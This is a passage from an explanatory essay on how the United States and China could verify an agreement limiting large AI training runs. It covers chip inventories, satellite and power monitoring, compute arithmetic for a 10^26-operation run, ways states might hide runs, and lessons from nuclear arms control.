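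**A limit on training** would forbid training runs above a certain size, perhaps until a developer had passed agreed tests. Each country would gain some assurance that the other was not racing ahead, and both would gain time. They would have to reveal where their large data centres are, how many chips these hold and roughly what the chips are doing. The limit would probably stop American companies first, because they have more computing power. Chinese companies would reveal how short of chips they are, which would help Washington judge how well its export controls work.

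**A treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence** would demand more of both countries than the other proposals. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival, published a draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in November 2025. It would limit both training and research that could make training more efficient. If MIRI is right about the danger, the treaty would let both countries survive. But they would give up the economic and military benefits of more advanced models for as long as the halt lasted. They would also have to reveal more than under any other proposal, because research takes place in offices and on laptops as well as in data centres.

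To address mistrust between the United States and China, the draft treaty would have each country run its own verification effort. The treaty's technical body would have to give both countries all its declarations, monitoring data and inspection results unfiltered, so that neither would have to rely on an international official's account of the other's conduct.

MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects official Chinese statements on AI risk, including TC260's warning about self-improving AI. These statements show that Chinese officials recognise the danger MIRI describes. Accepting foreign inspectors would be a much larger step, and Beijing has not offered to do so.

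### How to check a limit on training

If the two governments agreed on a limit, each would first declare its AI data centres, the chips inside them and any large training runs it expected. Inspectors could then compare the declaration, which proves nothing by itself, with other evidence. If they later found a site missing from it, the government concerned would have to explain why.

Inspectors would then build a chip inventory. The most thorough method is chain of custody, in which they follow each chip by its serial number from the factory to the data centre and then to the scrapyard. This is easier because few factories can make advanced chips, but it is difficult for chips that resellers and smugglers have already moved, and for Chinese chips whose production the United States cannot monitor. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also proposes using documents from the firms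 that supply data centres, because these sites need many specialised parts. For example, a large order for cooling equipment might lead inspectors to an undeclared data centre.

During visits, inspectors would count chips and look for places that could hide more. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the design of nuclear plants, and the same paper suggests similar checks on data centres to rule out secret rooms. Cameras could show whether anyone removed chips or tampered with monitoring equipment between visits.

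Inspectors can use satellites to look for undeclared sites without the host country's permission. Satellite images can show construction, power lines and cooling equipment, and infrared sensors can detect heat. Electricity records would be more precise, but a government or power company would have to hand them over.

Inspectors who know where the chips are still need to find out what they are being used for, because a data centre can use the same chips to train a new model or to answer questions for millions of users. Power use offers a clue. In a large training run, thousands of chips tend to work in step for weeks, while demand from users rises in the day and falls at night. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says only that such measurements "may" allow inspectors to tell development from deployment. The distinction is also becoming less clear, because in some modern training a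 model spends much of its time generating answers to practice problems, which looks a lot like serving users.

Power readings are also little use if the building contains other heavy computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore proposes separate data centres for AI, which it rates as highly feasible within one to two years. It also recommends keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, where a visit could expose other secrets.

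A better check would measure the size of a run directly without revealing the model. Britain and Norway built a prototype device for a similar problem in nuclear inspections. It measured the radiation from an object and showed inspectors only whether the object passed, so they did not learn how a warhead was made. An equivalent for AI would report whether a run had stayed below the limit and keep the data and the model private. Engineers would have to convince both governments that nobody could fool the device and that it was not a spying device.

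Finally, insiders could report a secret training run that instruments miss, since it would need engineers and some of them may object. MIRI's draft protects whistleblowers and cites the EU's AI Act, which extends existing European protections to people who report violations. But a Chinese engineer seems very unlikely to feel safe enough to report a secret state project to foreigners, and an American with a security clearance would also risk prison.

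| Method | What governments could use now | What still needs work |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Company reports and official registers | A common form and threshold |
| Chip inventories | Sales and export records | Tracking old, smuggled and Chinese-made chips |
| Site inspections | Methods from nuclear inspections | Access rules that protect company secrets |
| Satellites and power | Images, heat readings and electricity records | Finding small or disguised sites |
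| Workload checks | Measurements of total power use | Secure devices that measure a run and hide the model |
| Whistleblowers | Legal protection in some places | Safe ways to report across borders |

### A run of 10^26 operations

An agreement could set a limit of 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order. An Nvidia H200 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers, but chips don't reach full speed in practice. At 40 percent use, a chip with that speed does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so reaching the limit would take 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. A developer could reach it in 289 days with 10,000 chips or 29 days with 100,000.

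These two runs would leave different evidence. If each chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, draws 1.4 kilowatts, the larger site needs 140 megawatts, about as much as 120,000 American homes. Its substation and cooling plant would be hard to hide from a satellite. But the run lasts only a month, so it could fall between two quarterly inspections. An inspector would need meters or cameras that recorded continuously.

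The smaller site needs 14 megawatts, less than many factories use, and its 10,000 chips could fit inside an ordinary industrial building. Satellites would therefore be much less useful here than purchase records and informants. The developer would have to keep the secret for more than nine months, which gives an insider plenty of time to talk. The developer could also divide the chips among ten sites of 1,000 each. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that scattering training this way makes inspections less effective, though chain of custody and whistleblowers would still work.

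Inspectors could use an inventory to catch the diversion of declared chips with little effort. Suppose a country declares a million chips and has secretly moved 10,000 of them, or 1 percent. An inspector who asks to see 300 chips, chosen at random by serial number, has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. Some chips will be missing for innocent reasons, so the country would have to keep its broken chips for inspection.

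The sample cannot detect chips that never appeared on the list. Inspectors would have to know about more than 99 percent of the country's chips to rule out a secret run of this size within a year, and after years of smuggling, nobody can promise that today. A single company could also obtain enough chips for such a run, since several Chinese internet firms have reportedly received about 10,000 H200s each.

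Better methods would weaken the limit even if nobody hid any chips. Training with 8-bit numbers roughly doubles the speed of an H200, so the run on 10,000 chips would take about 145 days, and an inspector who assumed 16-bit numbers would count only half the computing used. Algorithms also improve. If the computing needed to reach the same ability halved each year, after three years developers could match today's 10^26 model with an eighth of the computing. That run would be far below the limit, and 10,000 hidden chips could finish it in 36 days.

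A developer could also train a model in several stages, each below the limit, or train it on a stronger model's answers. So the rule would have to count all the computing that went into a model, and the governments would have to lower the limit as methods improved. Each reduction makes verification harder. A cheat with 10,000 hidden chips would need almost eight years to exceed a limit of 10^27 operations, but one with 1,000 chips could exceed a limit of 10^25 in 289 days. This is a serious problem for a treaty like MIRI's, which needs low limits to stop progress and so depends on finding small groups of chips.

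### Objections, and what arms control teaches

Companies and armed forces will object that inspectors could steal secrets. This objection has stopped verification before. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts how American drug companies, fearing for their trade secrets, lobbied in the 1990s against a protocol for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention. AI companies have at least as much to lose, since a thief could copy a model onto a few drives. But an inspector can count chips and read a power meter without access to the model. The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets plant owners cover sensitive equipment during a visit, and similar rules could apply to data centres.

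That convention also partly answers the objection about sovereignty. China has been a member since 1997 and admits international inspectors, including to commercial chemical plants, so its belief in cyber sovereignty has not stopped it from accepting inspections it consents to. Consent would be harder to get for AI, because China gave up little by renouncing chemical weapons but regards AI as essential to its economy and armed forces. The Trump administration would be just as hard to persuade.

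David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, thinks that cheating makes an agreement worthless. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said in September, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), contrasting AI with the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. He is right about small runs and new algorithms, but he overstates the problem for the largest runs, because a site with 100,000 chips is difficult to hide. By contrast, Xiao Qian writes that the main obstacles are "less technical than political". That is true of the exchanges on misuse that she was discussing, but checking workloads reliably requires new technology as well as goodwill.

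American and Soviet negotiators handled a similar problem by limiting their agreements to what each side could check. Their 1963 test ban, which Britain also signed, covered nuclear explosions in the air, under water and in space, but left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on inspections. For the arms limits of the early 1970s, they relied on satellites and other "national technical means", and only later accepted regular visits to each other's missile sites. An AI agreement could likewise begin with training runs so large that satellites could probably find the data centres, and leave smaller runs until the methods for checking them improve. It would then miss some dangerous models, as the test ban missed underground tests.

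Detection does not guarantee compliance either. MIRI's draft cites the IAEA's use of other states' intelligence to demand a special inspection in North Korea, but North Korea refused the inspection in 1993 and later built a bomb. The draft also borrows wording on satellites from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the INF Treaty on shorter-range missiles, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and New START. None of the four is in force today, because the United States left the first two, the test ban never took effect, and New START has expired. An agreement can still do a lot of good without lasting forever. The INF Treaty lasted three decades and eliminated nearly 2,700 missiles before the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of breaking it.

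AI also differs from nuclear weapons in other ways. Missiles have no civilian use, whereas AI chips are used in hospitals and shops, and private companies own most of them. Anyone can copy a trained model in minutes, but copying a missile takes a factory. A limit on training would not affect dangerous models whose weights are already public. The United States and the Soviet Union also had roughly equal arsenals when they agreed to limits, whereas China would be agreeing to remain behind the United States.

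Some researchers therefore expect verification to start without China. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* discusses an international agency that would inspect data centres, and says one made up of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, because of general hostility, Chinese anger over chip controls and Western fear of espionage. Access to American chips could encourage countries to join. Such an agency could usefully test inspection methods among friendly governments, but Beijing would see it as another exclusive group, and American companies would still have no assurance about their Chinese competitors.

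The hardest objection to answer may be that AI advances too quickly for treaty negotiations to keep up. New START took about a year to negotiate, even though both teams were experienced and could build on earlier treaties. During a year of negotiations over AI, new training methods could make the agreed threshold obsolete. One reply is to write a short treaty that sets duties and leaves the numerical limits to a technical committee, which could revise them every six months. The United States and China would then have to either trust that committee or give each other a veto and risk leaving the limits unchanged while the models improve.
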